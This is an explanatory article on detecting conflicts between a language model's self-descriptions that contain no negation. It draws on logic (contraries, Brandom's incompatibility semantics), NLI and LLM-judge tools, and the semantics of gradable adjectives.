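# Detecting conflict between a language model's own statements when neither contains a negation

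## What it means for a model's statements to conflict

Two of a language model's statements about the world or about itself can conflict even when neither contains a negation. For example, a model might say "I keep my opinions to myself" when asked how it handles controversial subjects, and say "I am outspoken" in another conversation. Most readers would notice the conflict at once, but software has more trouble detecting it. A search for "not", "no" or "never" finds nothing in either sentence. A fact-checking program that compares claims with an encyclopedia or search results cannot detect the conflict either, because no reference work records how outspoken the model is.

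The pair is invented, but researchers do give models self-descriptions like these. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models personality questionnaires with oppositely worded items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". They presented each item in a fresh conversation, so a model's earlier answers were not in its context.

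### Contradictories, contraries and kinds of opposite

Logicians since Aristotle have distinguished contradictories from contraries. Formal negation is an explicit marker, such as "not", "no" or "never", that turns a statement into its denial. It turns "She is sitting" into "She is not sitting", and those two sentences are contradictories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) defines contradictories as statements that cannot both be true and cannot both be false. Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives the example of "He is happy" and "He is sad". Both are false of a man in an even mood. The opening pair are also contraries, because a model that gives its view only when a user asks for it is neither outspoken nor especially reserved.

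This matters for detection because a statement has, in effect, only one contradictory but may have many contraries, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) credits to the philosopher Peter Geach. Any two contradictories of a statement are true in exactly the same circumstances. Contraries can differ more, as "I am outspoken" excludes "I keep my opinions to myself", "I rarely speak up" and "I go along with whatever the user thinks". A program can build a sentence's contradictory by inserting a "not", but it cannot list the contraries that way. Also, if one contrary is true, the other must be false, but if one is false, the other need not be true. For example, a model that does not keep its opinions to itself may still not be outspoken.

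Whether a sentence contains a negation is not always clear. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" are contraries despite the "un-", since Socrates might be neither. The logician Gottlob Frege compared "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives forever" and "Christ is mortal", and asked which of these thoughts is affirmative and which negative. The word "not" in one of two statements also doesn't mean that they conflict, since "I am outspoken" and "I am not shy" can both be true.

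There are several kinds of opposite words. Gradable antonyms, such as hot and cold, lie on a scale with a middle range, and where each word starts to apply depends on the context and on what the speaker is comparing the thing with. Complementary opposites, such as odd and even, have no middle. Relational opposites, such as teacher and pupil, describe the same relation from each participant's side.

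These pairs of opposite words behave quite differently in statements. "The soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are contraries. "The number is odd" and "the number is even" are contradictories if the number is whole. (Aristotle classed odd and even as contraries without a middle. He held that only statements can be contradictories, and that any two words may both fail to apply to something.) "Ana is Ben's teacher" and "Ben is Ana's pupil" do not conflict, because they state the same fact. A program that flags every pair of opposite words as a possible conflict will flag this pair by mistake.

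### Consistency, truth and a method with the same name

Self-consistency, in the sense that matters here, is the degree to which a model's own statements can stand together, whether or not they are true. Unfortunately the same word names a popular decoding method, that is, a way of choosing a model's output. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning on one question many times over, discarded the reasoning, and returned the final answer that the largest number of attempts had reached. With m attempts and final answers a₁ to aₘ, the method picks

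the answer a for which the count of attempts with aᵢ = a is largest.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote does not measure whether the reasoning paths contradict one another, or whether a single path contradicts itself. It also requires answers from a fixed set, such as numbers, so that a program can count matching ones. Wang and colleagues remarked that open text would require a measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. The opening pair needs such a measure because it contains nothing to count.

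A model can be consistent in either sense and still be wrong, as when it names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every conversation. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) notes that a false statement may be internally coherent. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how well the agreement rate behind the majority vote tracks correctness. Participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from several models on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 repeated one answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases, and in 48% of those cases the repeated answer was wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent but right slightly more often. Both models are old, and these rates will not carry over to their successors. Newer models can still be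 consistent and wrong, though, since a shared misconception produces agreement as readily as knowledge does.

A conflict proves that at least one of the statements is false, but not which one, or whether both are. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, collected pairs of conflicting sentences that ChatGPT had produced about the same subject. According to their annotations, both sentences were false in 63.1% of the pairs. Two contrary statements can both be false. For example, if a model gives a man's year of birth once as 1955 and once as 1960, he may have been born in 1958. Conflicts are still useful because a program can look for them without a reference work. Mündler and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute the claims in 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions using text online.

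A model's description of itself would be true if it matched the model's behaviour, which takes a separate test to check. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves, on traits such as boldness and guardedness, with ratings by people. For a subset of nine models, the two were unrelated or inversely related on every trait except verbosity, so a model could consistently call itself outspoken without being outspoken.

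Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general way to write such requirements down. Their consistency function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the model's outputs, y₁ and y₂. Its value is higher when the outputs are consistent, for instance 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. A developer can then measure the average of φ, or train the model to raise it, often without an outside source of truth. The two outputs can be answers to related questions, or a self-description and an example of the model's behaviour. Pres and colleagues concede that a model can score well by giving answers too cautious to conflict. For example, a model that answers "I try to be balanced" to every question about itself would never contradict itself. The notation also doesn't specify how to compute φ, which is the difficulty with the opening pair.

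### Three tools for comparing two statements

The cheapest way to fill in φ is with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a sentence, and a neural network produces it in such a way that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. The usual score for closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (√(u₁² + … + uₙ²) × √(v₁² + … + vₙ²))

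Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. The formula doesn't refer to contradiction, so anyone who uses it to find conflicts is assuming that conflicting statements have a lower cosine similarity than agreeing ones.

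An entailment classifier, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, define the label as entailment if the hypothesis is necessarily true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it is necessarily false, and neutral if neither holds. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with photo captions. Given the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", it is definitely true that there are animals outdoors (entailment), it might be true that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and it is definitely false that the pets are sitting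 on a couch (contradiction), because dogs cannot run and sit at once.

That last pair has no "not" in it, and both captions could be false of a photo of sleeping dogs. So the classifier's "contradiction" label covers contraries as well as what logicians call contradictories, and it includes the opening pair, at least by definition. In practice, annotators don't always agree on the labels. When Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs, all five matched in 58.3% of cases.

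The third tool is a language model acting as judge, either the same model or another one. Mündler and colleagues gave the judge the opening of a description of a computer scientist and two statements about his date of birth, then asked it to explain whether the statements were contradictory before answering yes or no. The prompt in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) tells the judge to ignore factual correctness and check only whether two responses name the same person, place or organisation as the answer. This cleanly separates consistency from truth, but it doesn't help when the answer is a trait.

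Language models make mistakes when they judge whether statements conflict. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but language models in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) failed to treat the relation as symmetric in 49 contradiction pairs, about one in ten. Judges can also miss conflicts when they see too little context. *VISTA* (2025) gave judges the full dialogue as well as the single claims they had been checking. Their F1 score, which combines the share of conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that were real, rose by 9.3 points for GPT-4o and 61.2 points for GPT-5, mostly because the models found conflicts they had previously missed.

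### What a detector has to settle first

Under Aristotle's law of non-contradiction, the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. A detector that ignores the conditions about time and respect will make mistakes, however well it compares words.

Whether two statements conflict depends on whether they are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues consider two sentences about a sunken boat, one placing the wreck in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but not if there were two boats. Assuming that any two sentences describe the same event has absurd results, because a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court would then contradict one about someone eating a sandwich for lunch. Bowman and colleagues solved this by tying both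 sentences to a single photo. When a model describes itself, "I" refers to the same speaker in both statements only if the same model made them. If the developer replaced the model with a new version between the two conversations, the statements come from two speakers.

Whether two statements conflict depends partly on when they were made, because speakers may change their minds. *AbductionBench* (2026) instructs its judge to count a contradiction in a model's reasoning only if the model never acknowledges or resolves it. *TWIST* (2026), a proposed benchmark for conversational memory, pairs each real reversal with a look-alike on the same topic, such as nostalgia, a hypothetical or an admitted change of mind. A program that flags every mention of the topic will find all the reversals but still fail, because it also flags the look-alikes.

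"In the same respect" is the vaguest condition. If a model is outspoken about mathematical errors but silent about party politics, both statements in the opening pair describe it fairly but leave out the qualification. Test designers disagree about when a difference in qualification counts as a conflict. *RankJudge* (2026) has models generate subtle self-contradictions by shifting a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" later becomes "one of several factors". Read literally, the two phrases are compatible, since the primary factor can be one of several. The judge in *AbductionBench* is instructed not to flag a later step that merely refines an earlier one, so it might reasonably accept the pair.

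Last, two statements conflict only if the speaker is committed to both. The rubric in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), which checks a user's turns against a profile, exempts "imagine I were a chef", role-play in a creative-writing task and remarks about a friend who is a chef. It also exempts opinions, preferences and emotions, which suits a check on someone's age or job but would miss many conflicts between self-descriptions. Quoted statements don't commit the person quoting them either. In an example from *RefusalBench* (2025), a witness first tells the police that a car was blue and then swears that it was green. Someone who reports both statements has not contradicted themselves, even though the witness has. For a model, the most common source of false conflicts is probably an assigned role. If a user has asked it to play a blunt newspaper columnist, "I am outspoken" describes the columnist rather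 than the model.

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) combines several of these checks in one detector. A language model first breaks each turn of a dialogue into triples of subject, relation and object, and labels each triple as a statement, a piece of advice or a hypothetical. The program then compares triples that have the same subject and the same label, leaving out earlier claims that the user has since asked to revise. It looks first for a negation marker in only one of the two triples, then for a pair from a hand-made dictionary of opposites (increases and decreases, causes and prevents), then for mismatched numbers, and finally for suspicious combinations of cosine scores.

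The program would probably never compare the two self-descriptions in the opening pair. To avoid spurious matches, Shil and Samui exclude generic words, including "I", as subjects of a comparison, so the pair would be skipped unless the first step replaced the pronoun with a name. If the program did compare them, it would find no negation marker, and a dictionary of single opposites is unlikely to list "outspoken" against a phrase like "keep my opinions to myself".

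## Theory of incompatibility: how claims exclude each other without a "not"

A dictionary of opposites lists pairs of words that exclude each other, so whoever compiles it needs some idea of what exclusion is. Logicians, computational linguists and philosophers of language have given different accounts, which disagree about ordinary sentences. Three examples are the self-descriptions "I am outspoken" and "I keep my opinions to myself", the pair "This patch is red all over" and "This patch is green all over", and the pair "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally".

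### Impossible together, or just very unlikely

*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) states the strict logical definition, that two sentences contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. By this definition the boat sentences do not conflict, since Sally could sell John a dinghy in May and buy a yacht from him in June. The self-descriptions probably don't conflict either, since a model could be outspoken about mathematics and discreet about politics. The colour sentences conflict only if no possible world contains a patch that is red and green all over. Most people would agree that none does, but they know this from the meanings of the colour words, not from the definition.

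The strict definition also produces conflicts that nobody would want reported. "Seven is even" is false in every possible world, so it cannot be true together with "The soup is hot", and the two sentences count as contradictory.

For at least the first of these reasons, de Marneffe and colleagues adopted a looser definition, in which two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". The boat sentences then count as a contradiction, even though each person could have sold a boat to the other. The looser definition fits people's intuitions better and suits someone looking for discrepancies between two descriptions of the same event.

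As with the two sentences about a sunken boat, whether these sentences conflict depends on whether they describe one event or two. A single sale cannot go in both directions, so if there was only one, the sentences conflict even by the strict definition. They are unlikely to both be true mainly because two sales are unlikely. To match readers' intuitions, de Marneffe and colleagues assume that matching phrases refer to the same thing unless there is clear evidence against it. In one of their examples, one sentence says a woman stabbed her partner because she didn't want to watch a football match, and the other says "a woman" passionately wanted to watch it. Readers assume both sentences are about the same woman.

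It is safer to assume that two sentences describe the same event when such events are rare. President Kennedy was killed only once, so a sentence that puts his murder in Texas contradicts one that puts it in Washington. But two reports of attacks on Iraqi army convoys near different towns more likely describe two attacks.

Self-descriptions fit this scheme badly. "I am outspoken" reports a lasting disposition rather than an event, so judging whether two such claims conflict means judging how likely one speaker is to have both dispositions. People judge this from their experience of other people. That experience would be a poor guide if a language model combined traits that people seldom combine, as it might well do.

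There is also a technical problem with the wording. "My aunt won the lottery twice" and "Today is Tuesday" are extremely unlikely to be true together, but only because the first is so unlikely by itself. A natural repair is to ask whether the two are much less likely together than they would be if they had nothing to do with each other:

P(A and B) is far below P(A) × P(B)

The lottery pair no longer counts as a contradiction, but unfortunately the boat pair may not either. People who have sold someone a boat are more likely than strangers to buy one from that person, so unless we assume a single sale, each sentence makes the other more probable.

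De Marneffe and colleagues also count conflicting reports from different sources as contradictions. In their example, eyewitnesses said that Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead in 2005, had jumped over a ticket barrier, while leaked documents suggested that he had walked into the station casually. This label makes sense when comparing sources, but not when testing a model's self-consistency, because a model that quotes both reports asserts neither.

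### The colour problem

In the *Tractatus* (1921), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the only impossibility is logical impossibility, and that the simplest statements are independent of one another. The colour pair is a problem for this view because "this patch is red" and "this patch is green" cannot both be true, yet they have the same logical form as "this patch is red" and "this patch is square", which can. Wittgenstein expected that deeper analysis of the colour words would reveal a formal contradiction between red and green.

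According to *Negation, material incompatibilities and inferential thickness*, by 1929 Wittgenstein had to admit that some exclusions, such as the one between red and green, do not reduce to formal contradictions. He came to think of statements as belonging to systems, such as the system of colours. "Not red" leaves many other colours open, and in some systems a negation leaves infinitely many alternatives. Lengths work the same way, since a rod that is three metres long cannot also be any other length.

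One can force a formal contradiction by defining "red" as "not green, not blue, not yellow" and so on, but whoever writes the definition must still know which colors red excludes.

This kind of exclusion is called material incompatibility. It comes from what the words mean, not from logical form. Kürbis (2019) remarks in *An Argument for Minimal Logic* that formal logic reveals little about the content of "red" and "green", and so little about whether they are incompatible. Some philosophers have concluded that incompatibility is the basic notion and that negation should be explained in terms of it. Kürbis discusses Raphael Demos's 1917 proposal that "John is not at home" means that some contrary of "John is at home" is true, for example "John is at the store".

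### Brandom's construction

The American philosopher Robert Brandom formalized this idea in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), and Fermüller and Hafner restate his system compactly in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*. The system starts with a stock of claims and a specification of which sets of claims are incoherent, meaning that the claims in the set cannot all be held together. Two claims are incompatible if the set containing both is incoherent. These definitions do not use the concept of truth.

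The content of a claim p is then everything that is incompatible with it, written I(p). Entailment follows from this:

p entails q if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p, that is, if I(q) is contained in I(p)

Five claims about the colour of a patch, each meaning that the patch is that colour all over, are enough to show how claims can exclude each other without a "not".

| Claim | Incompatible with |
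|---|---|
| red | green, blue |
| scarlet | crimson, green, blue |
| crimson | scarlet, green, blue |
| green | red, scarlet, crimson, blue |
| blue | red, scarlet, crimson, green |

Scarlet entails red because everything incompatible with red (here, green and blue) is also incompatible with scarlet. Red does not entail scarlet, because crimson is incompatible with scarlet but not with red. In general, a more specific claim rules out more other claims.

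The result depends heavily on which claims are in the table. If it had only red, scarlet and green, the rows for red and scarlet would both contain just "green". Red would then entail scarlet, which is wrong.

The negation of p is the weakest claim that is incompatible with p. "Green" is incompatible with "red" but is too strong to be its negation, since it also excludes blue. Brandom's rule is that a claim is incompatible with "not p" exactly when it entails p, so the row for "not red" would contain red, scarlet and crimson. The rows for green and blue both include those three, so green and blue each entail "not red". With only these colours available, "not red" amounts to "green or blue". Giacomo Turbanti's doctoral thesis gives the general version, that negation is the disjunction of all the contraries. Joining the contraries with "and" would not work, since a patch cannot be green and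 blue all over.

This also explains how a conflict without a "not" is related to one with a "not". If "I keep my opinions to myself" is incompatible with "I am outspoken", then it entails "I am not outspoken", which contradicts "I am outspoken" by its form alone. Someone has to supply the incompatibility before logic can be used to derive the contradiction. For the boat sentences, whoever draws up the list has to decide whether to read them as describing the same sale, and the theory has no rule for deciding this.

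Brandom works with sets of claims because some conflicts arise only among three or more. In his example, "This is a blackberry", "this is red" and "this is ripe" cannot all be true, since ripe blackberries are black, but any two of them can. A model might produce a similar trio about itself: "I give my view on anything users ask about", "I keep my political views to myself" and "Users often ask me about politics". Each pair is consistent, so a program that only compares statements two at a time would miss the conflict.

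### Commitment and entitlement

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom defines incompatibility by what speakers are entitled to claim, rather than by whether two claims can both be true. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, which others may ask them to defend, and an entitlement is the right to make a claim. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. For example, a speaker can say that a patch is red all over and also that it is green all over, but committing to either claim removes their entitlement to the other.

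This reading suits the statements of one speaker better than the two definitions based on truth do. Ana breaks the rule if she calls the patch both red and green, but if she calls it red and Ben calls it green, they disagree without either of them breaking it. The definitions based on possible worlds and probabilities treat these cases alike because they apply to sentences regardless of who said them. The rule also lets Ana resolve the conflict by taking back one of the claims, even if nobody has found out which is false.

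An account based on commitments also covers speech that is neither true nor false, such as instructions. "Take the tablets with food" conflicts with "Take the tablets on an empty stomach", but "Take the tablets" does not conflict with "Drink some water". Asking whether both instructions can be true would not distinguish these pairs, because instructions are never true. A model that gives the first pair has given advice that nobody can follow, and a record of its commitments would show this.

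For language models, the hard part is deciding which statements belong on the record. This is fairly clear within one conversation. But the opening pair comes from two conversations, and in the second the model may have no access to what it said in the first. The people running the test have to decide whether its commitments carry over. Presumably the commitments should carry over if the test is meant to measure whether the model has a stable character.

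### Objections to the theory

Several critics argue that the formal system does less than Brandom hoped. *Modality in Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics* reports that the original treatment of necessity collapses into ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Turbanti's thesis explains how this happens with Brandom's first definition, under which a claim is incompatible with "necessarily p" if it is compatible with something that excludes p. Because this definition depends only on claims within a single family of mutually compatible claims, "necessarily p" is equivalent to p.

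Brandom noticed the mistake and replaced the definition. Under the new definition, the formulas that hold in every model are those of S5, a standard logic of necessity. Turbanti thinks S5 is still too crude and adds possible worlds, which he builds from the incompatibilities. A world is a set of compatible claims to which no other claim can be added without incoherence. The colour table yields four worlds: red with scarlet, red with crimson, green alone, and blue alone. Since this construction uses only the notion of compatibility, Turbanti argues that it leaves Brandom's project intact.

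None of this affects a comparison of two plain statements that don't contain "necessarily". Material incompatibility also doesn't have to lead to classical logic. Brandom gets classical logic because of the rule he chose for negation, and Kürbis argues that incompatibility by itself supports only minimal logic, a weaker system in which a contradiction does not entail every statement. That seems closer to how people treat speakers who contradict themselves, since they don't conclude that the speaker is now committed to everything.

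A more damaging criticism targets Brandom's claim that the incompatibilities of negated sentences can be computed from those of simpler sentences. Fermüller shows in *Some Critical Remarks on Incompatibility Semantics* that in general they cannot, and Fermüller and Hafner give an example. Their language has just two sentences, "It is raining in Vienna" and "It is raining in New York". The two are compatible, so nothing in the language is incompatible with either, and by the definition of entailment each entails the other. Brandom's proof requires these entailments to survive when "It is not raining in Vienna" is added, but they survive only if rain in New York is incompatible with the lack of rain in Vienna, which is absurd.

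If the language had included "It is dry in Vienna" and "It is dry in New York" from the start, neither sentence about rain would entail the other. But blaming the example's unrealistically small language is a weak general defence, because Brandom's axioms don't guarantee that every claim has such a contrary in the language. The scarlet and red example has the same difficulty, because a theory that gets meaning from exclusions gives wrong answers when exclusions are missing.

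Philosophers also disagree about whether incompatibility must be symmetric, so that if p excludes q then q excludes p. Brandom's definition makes it symmetric, because the set containing p and q is the same in either order. Francesco Berto also takes it to be symmetric, and Ryan Simonelli has argued that it must be symmetric to serve its function in discourse. Apparent counterexamples in conversation arise because the speaker learns something between remarks. Someone can say "The shop may be open", walk up to the door and say "It's shut", because by then they no longer stand by the first remark. In the reverse order, with no new information in between, the remarks sound confused. If incompatibility were one-sided, speakers could escape a conflict by reordering their statements, which is a good reason to insist on symmetry.

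Formally, the whole theory of incompatibility can be restated in terms of truth, with "incompatible" meaning "cannot both be true". Fermüller and Hafner show that every specification of incoherent sets corresponds to a collection of ordinary assignments of true and false, where a set is incoherent exactly when every assignment makes at least one of its members false.

Defenders reply that this doesn't show which notion comes first. Kürbis points out that "cannot both be true" already contains a negation, so it cannot be the starting point for explaining negation. Kürbis also cites the philosopher Huw Price, who holds that recognising incompatibility is a more primitive ability than using "not". A child could see that a toy in the bath is not also in the cupboard before learning to say so. For software, the dispute matters little when the statements are true or false, since both readings lead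 to the same verdicts from the same list. It does matter for instructions, and for deciding whether two speakers or only one is responsible for a conflict.

### Conflicts that disappear in context

Brandom's system includes a rule called persistence, which says that an incoherent set of claims stays incoherent whatever one adds to it. But in ordinary conversation, additions often remove conflicts. Suppose a model says "I am outspoken" and "I keep my opinions to myself", then adds "The first is about mathematics and the second is about politics". Most readers would say the conflict is gone.

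A defender of persistence can answer that the third statement replaced the first two with narrower claims rather than adding to them, so the unqualified claims are still incompatible. This is a reasonable description, but it doesn't much help a program, which has to work out from the text whether a later sentence narrows an earlier one.

Dropping the rule requires deeper changes to the system. Turbanti shows in his thesis that if a set of claims entails each of its own members, which seems harmless, Brandom's definitions bring the rule back and again make every entailment survive the addition of any claim. The rule also supports a step in the proof that the meanings of complex sentences can be computed from those of simpler ones.

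A later chapter, *Exploring incompatibility* (Turbanti, 2017), takes up non-monotonic versions, in which new premises can defeat earlier conclusions. One version is "preferential". Preferential logics generally rank situations by how normal they are and draw conclusions from the most normal ones that fit the premises. On this approach, the opening pair would conflict by default, because an outspoken speaker normally shares their opinions, and the remark about mathematics and politics would remove the conflict by pointing to a less usual situation. Brandom gave up persistence in later work with Ulf Hlobil.

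The looser 2008 definition allows something similar if one judges likelihood in context. Once a reader knows that Sally and John both run boatyards, it's no longer so unlikely that each sold the other a boat.

If persistence holds, a program that finds two incompatible statements in a long transcript can stop, since nothing else in the transcript could remove the conflict. Without persistence, the program has to read the rest and judge whether anything there removes the conflict.

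### Where the list would come from

All of these systems take the incompatibilities between simple claims as given. So does even the alternative that Fermüller and Hafner propose, a game in which one player makes a claim and offers reasons for it. The other player looks for something incompatible with the claim, and the first has to show that it is also incompatible with the reasons. A player who claims "red" and gives "scarlet" as the reason can answer every challenge. If the claim and reason are swapped, the second player can win with "crimson", which is incompatible with "scarlet" but not with "red". To play, both players must already agree on which simple claims are incompatible.

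Writing such a list by hand is not feasible for ordinary language. A thousand claims form 499,500 pairs and over 166 million trios, and a language model can produce far more than a thousand different claims about itself. De Marneffe and colleagues took their opposites from databases, mainly WordNet, which links English words to their antonyms, and VerbOcean, which records relations between verbs. These databases cover single words, so they don't cover pairs like "said she did nothing wrong" and "accuses her", which de Marneffe and colleagues give as an example of a hard-to-detect contradiction. Methods for learning opposite words from text existed in 2008, but extending them to phrases was difficult because of how the data are distributed.

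Entailment classifiers and language models don't need the list because they learn from examples. In effect, they estimate whether people would call two given sentences incompatible. Brandom's theory puts constraints on these estimates, for instance that they should be symmetric and that scarlet should exclude whatever red excludes, but it can't establish whether the estimates are right.

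## Theory of degree: when opposite words exclude each other

Words of degree, such as "quick" and "slow", each cover part of a scale. Two claims about the same thing exclude each other if the parts they cover don't overlap, so nobody has to write out a list of incompatible claims. The hard part is finding where a word starts to apply, because that depends on the context and people disagree about it.

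### Two thresholds with a gap between them

*Scale Structure and the Semantic Typology of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2002) treats a gradable adjective as a relation between a thing and a degree, or point on a scale such as height or cost. In "Kim is six feet tall", the measurement supplies the degree. In "Kim is tall", the context must supply a threshold, and the sentence is true if Kim's height reaches it.

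"Short" uses the same scale in the opposite direction and has its own threshold. Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2019), in *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives*, use both thresholds in a program that draws inferences from English sentences. With T as the threshold for "tall" and S as the threshold for "short", their conditions amount to this:

x is tall if height(x) ≥ T, x is short if height(x) ≤ S, and S < T

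The last condition ensures that nobody is both tall and short, but it also leaves a gap. If adults count as tall from 180 cm and as short up to 165 cm, someone measuring 172 cm is neither, so "Kim is tall" and "Kim is short" are contraries.

Both thresholds depend on the comparison class, the group of things the speaker is judging against. Kennedy and McNally's example is the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was expensive compared with most things that have a price but inexpensive for a space mission. They also point out that people can change the comparison class mid-sentence, as in "Mercury is a small planet, but it's still quite large".

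Comparisons with "-er" or "more" don't need a threshold, so "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ana is shorter than Ben" exclude each other whatever counts as tall. But "Ana is taller than Ben" is compatible with "Ana is short", since Ben may be even shorter. A program that treats "taller" as a weaker form of "tall" will report conflicts that don't exist.

### Scales with an end point

Some gradable adjectives have a threshold that hardly changes with context. A table is wet if there is any water on it, and dry only if there is none. Kennedy and McNally call such adjectives absolute, and adjectives like "tall" and "expensive" relative. *Kennedy's Measure Function Approach*, a restatement of the theory in formal code, gives the general rule that the threshold is at the scale's end point if it has one, and that context sets the threshold if it doesn't.

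"Wet" and "dry" have their thresholds at the same end of the scale, with no gap between them, so "the table is wet" and "the table is dry" are contradictories. The same is true of "bent" and "straight". "Full" and "empty" are also absolute, but their thresholds are at opposite ends, and a half-full glass is neither. An absolute pair therefore produces contradictories only if both thresholds are at the same end.

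Kennedy and McNally use "absolutely" to test which scales have ends. "Absolutely dry" and "absolutely impossible" sound fine, but "absolutely tall" and "absolutely likely" sound odd. By this test, "possible" and "impossible" behave like "wet" and "dry", since an event is possible if it has any chance at all. "Likely" and "unlikely" behave like "tall" and "short", so an event can be neither. A detector that treated all probability words alike would get one of these pairs wrong.

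Absolute adjectives also create conflicts that relative ones don't. If one road is straighter than another, the second road must bend somewhere, so it isn't straight. So "Road A is straighter than road B" conflicts with "Road B is straight", but "Ana is taller than Ben" doesn't conflict with "Ben is tall".

People use absolute adjectives loosely. They call a large theatre empty when a handful of people have come, and say that a tank is full but could still be topped off. Kennedy and McNally reply that such sentences may be strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose. Siu challenges this account in *'Absolute' Adjectives in Belief Contexts* with the example of two towels described as both clean, though one is cleaner than the other. This would be a contradiction if "clean" meant "perfectly clean", but it doesn't sound like one. Whichever account is right, a detector that sets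 the threshold exactly at the end point will report conflicts that ordinary readers don't see.

### The view that vagueness comes first

Kennedy and McNally use degrees to explain "tall", while other linguists start from the plain use of "tall" and derive degrees from it. Kennedy (1999), in *Gradable Adjectives Denote Measure Functions, Not Partial Functions*, describes Ewan Klein's version of the second approach before arguing against it. In Klein's account, "tall" sorts a comparison class into people who are definitely tall, people who are definitely not, and an unclear middle. The sorting may change with the class, but it must respect the order of heights. If Ana is taller than Ben, no sorting may count Ben as tall and Ana as not. Klein can then define "Ana is taller than Ben" without degrees, as meaning that some permissible sorting makes "tall" true of Ana and false of Ben.

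Van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness and linguistics*, also takes the plain use as basic, but warns that this position is uncommon. One argument for the position is that "taller" looks as if it comes from "tall". Kennedy concedes in a later survey, *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, that no known language requires an extra word or ending to turn an adjective like "tall" into a plain description. If the basic meaning of "tall" relates people to degrees, something unpronounced has to supply the threshold, and Kennedy calls this a mystery that his side hasn't solved.

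Kennedy's main argument against Klein uses sentences that compare opposites. "Alice is shorter than Carmen is tall" sounds wrong, but Klein's rule requires only a sorting that makes Alice short and Carmen not tall, which should be easy to find. Very small differences are also a problem for Klein. If Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm, "Kim is taller than Lee" is fine but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" is not. On Klein's account, the first sentence is true because the line between tall and not tall can be drawn between their heights, so the same line should make the second acceptable.

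On both views, nothing is both tall and short by a single standard. They differ when Kim's height is in between, where "Kim is tall" is false if there are two thresholds, and neither true nor false in Klein's account. Klein's view is attractive for software because it requires only a ranking. Outspokenness has no standard unit of measurement, but people can often tell which of two speakers is more outspoken.

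### A test for overlapping ranges

The degree account suggests a simple test for conflict. Take each claim, write down the range of degrees that would make it true, and see whether the ranges overlap. With R(A) as the range for claim A:

A and B conflict if R(A) and R(B) have no degree in common

If the two ranges also cover the whole scale together, the claims are contradictories. Otherwise, they are contraries. If R(A) lies entirely inside R(B), then A entails B. This method is derived from the theory and is not a published detector, though some published systems come close to it.

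Suppose a model makes two claims about the same refund. The thresholds below are invented.

| First claim | Second claim | Days that fit both |
|---|---|---|
| It was quick (5 or fewer) | It was slow (10 or more) | None |
| It was quick for an international transfer (12 or fewer) | It was slow for a card payment (4 or more) | 4 to 12 |
| It was quick (5 or fewer) | It took three weeks (21) | None |

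The claims in the first pair conflict, and they are contraries because a refund that took 7 days was neither quick nor slow. Both claims in the second pair are true of an 8-day refund to a foreign customer's card, which is both an international transfer and a card payment. A dictionary of opposites would wrongly flag the second pair and miss the third, which contains no opposite words.

The test also applies to amounts and frequencies. *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules* (2023) lists "quantitative mismatch" as a type of contradiction, such as "rare" against "common", and calls it subtle because it requires inferences about relative measures. *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements* (2018) describes recommendations whose numbers differ but which are compatible. One organisation recommends at least 150 minutes of exercise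 a week, another 150 to 300 minutes, and a third at least 30 minutes a day. The last comes to 210 minutes a week, so anyone who exercises 210 to 300 minutes a week, spread evenly over the days, follows all three.

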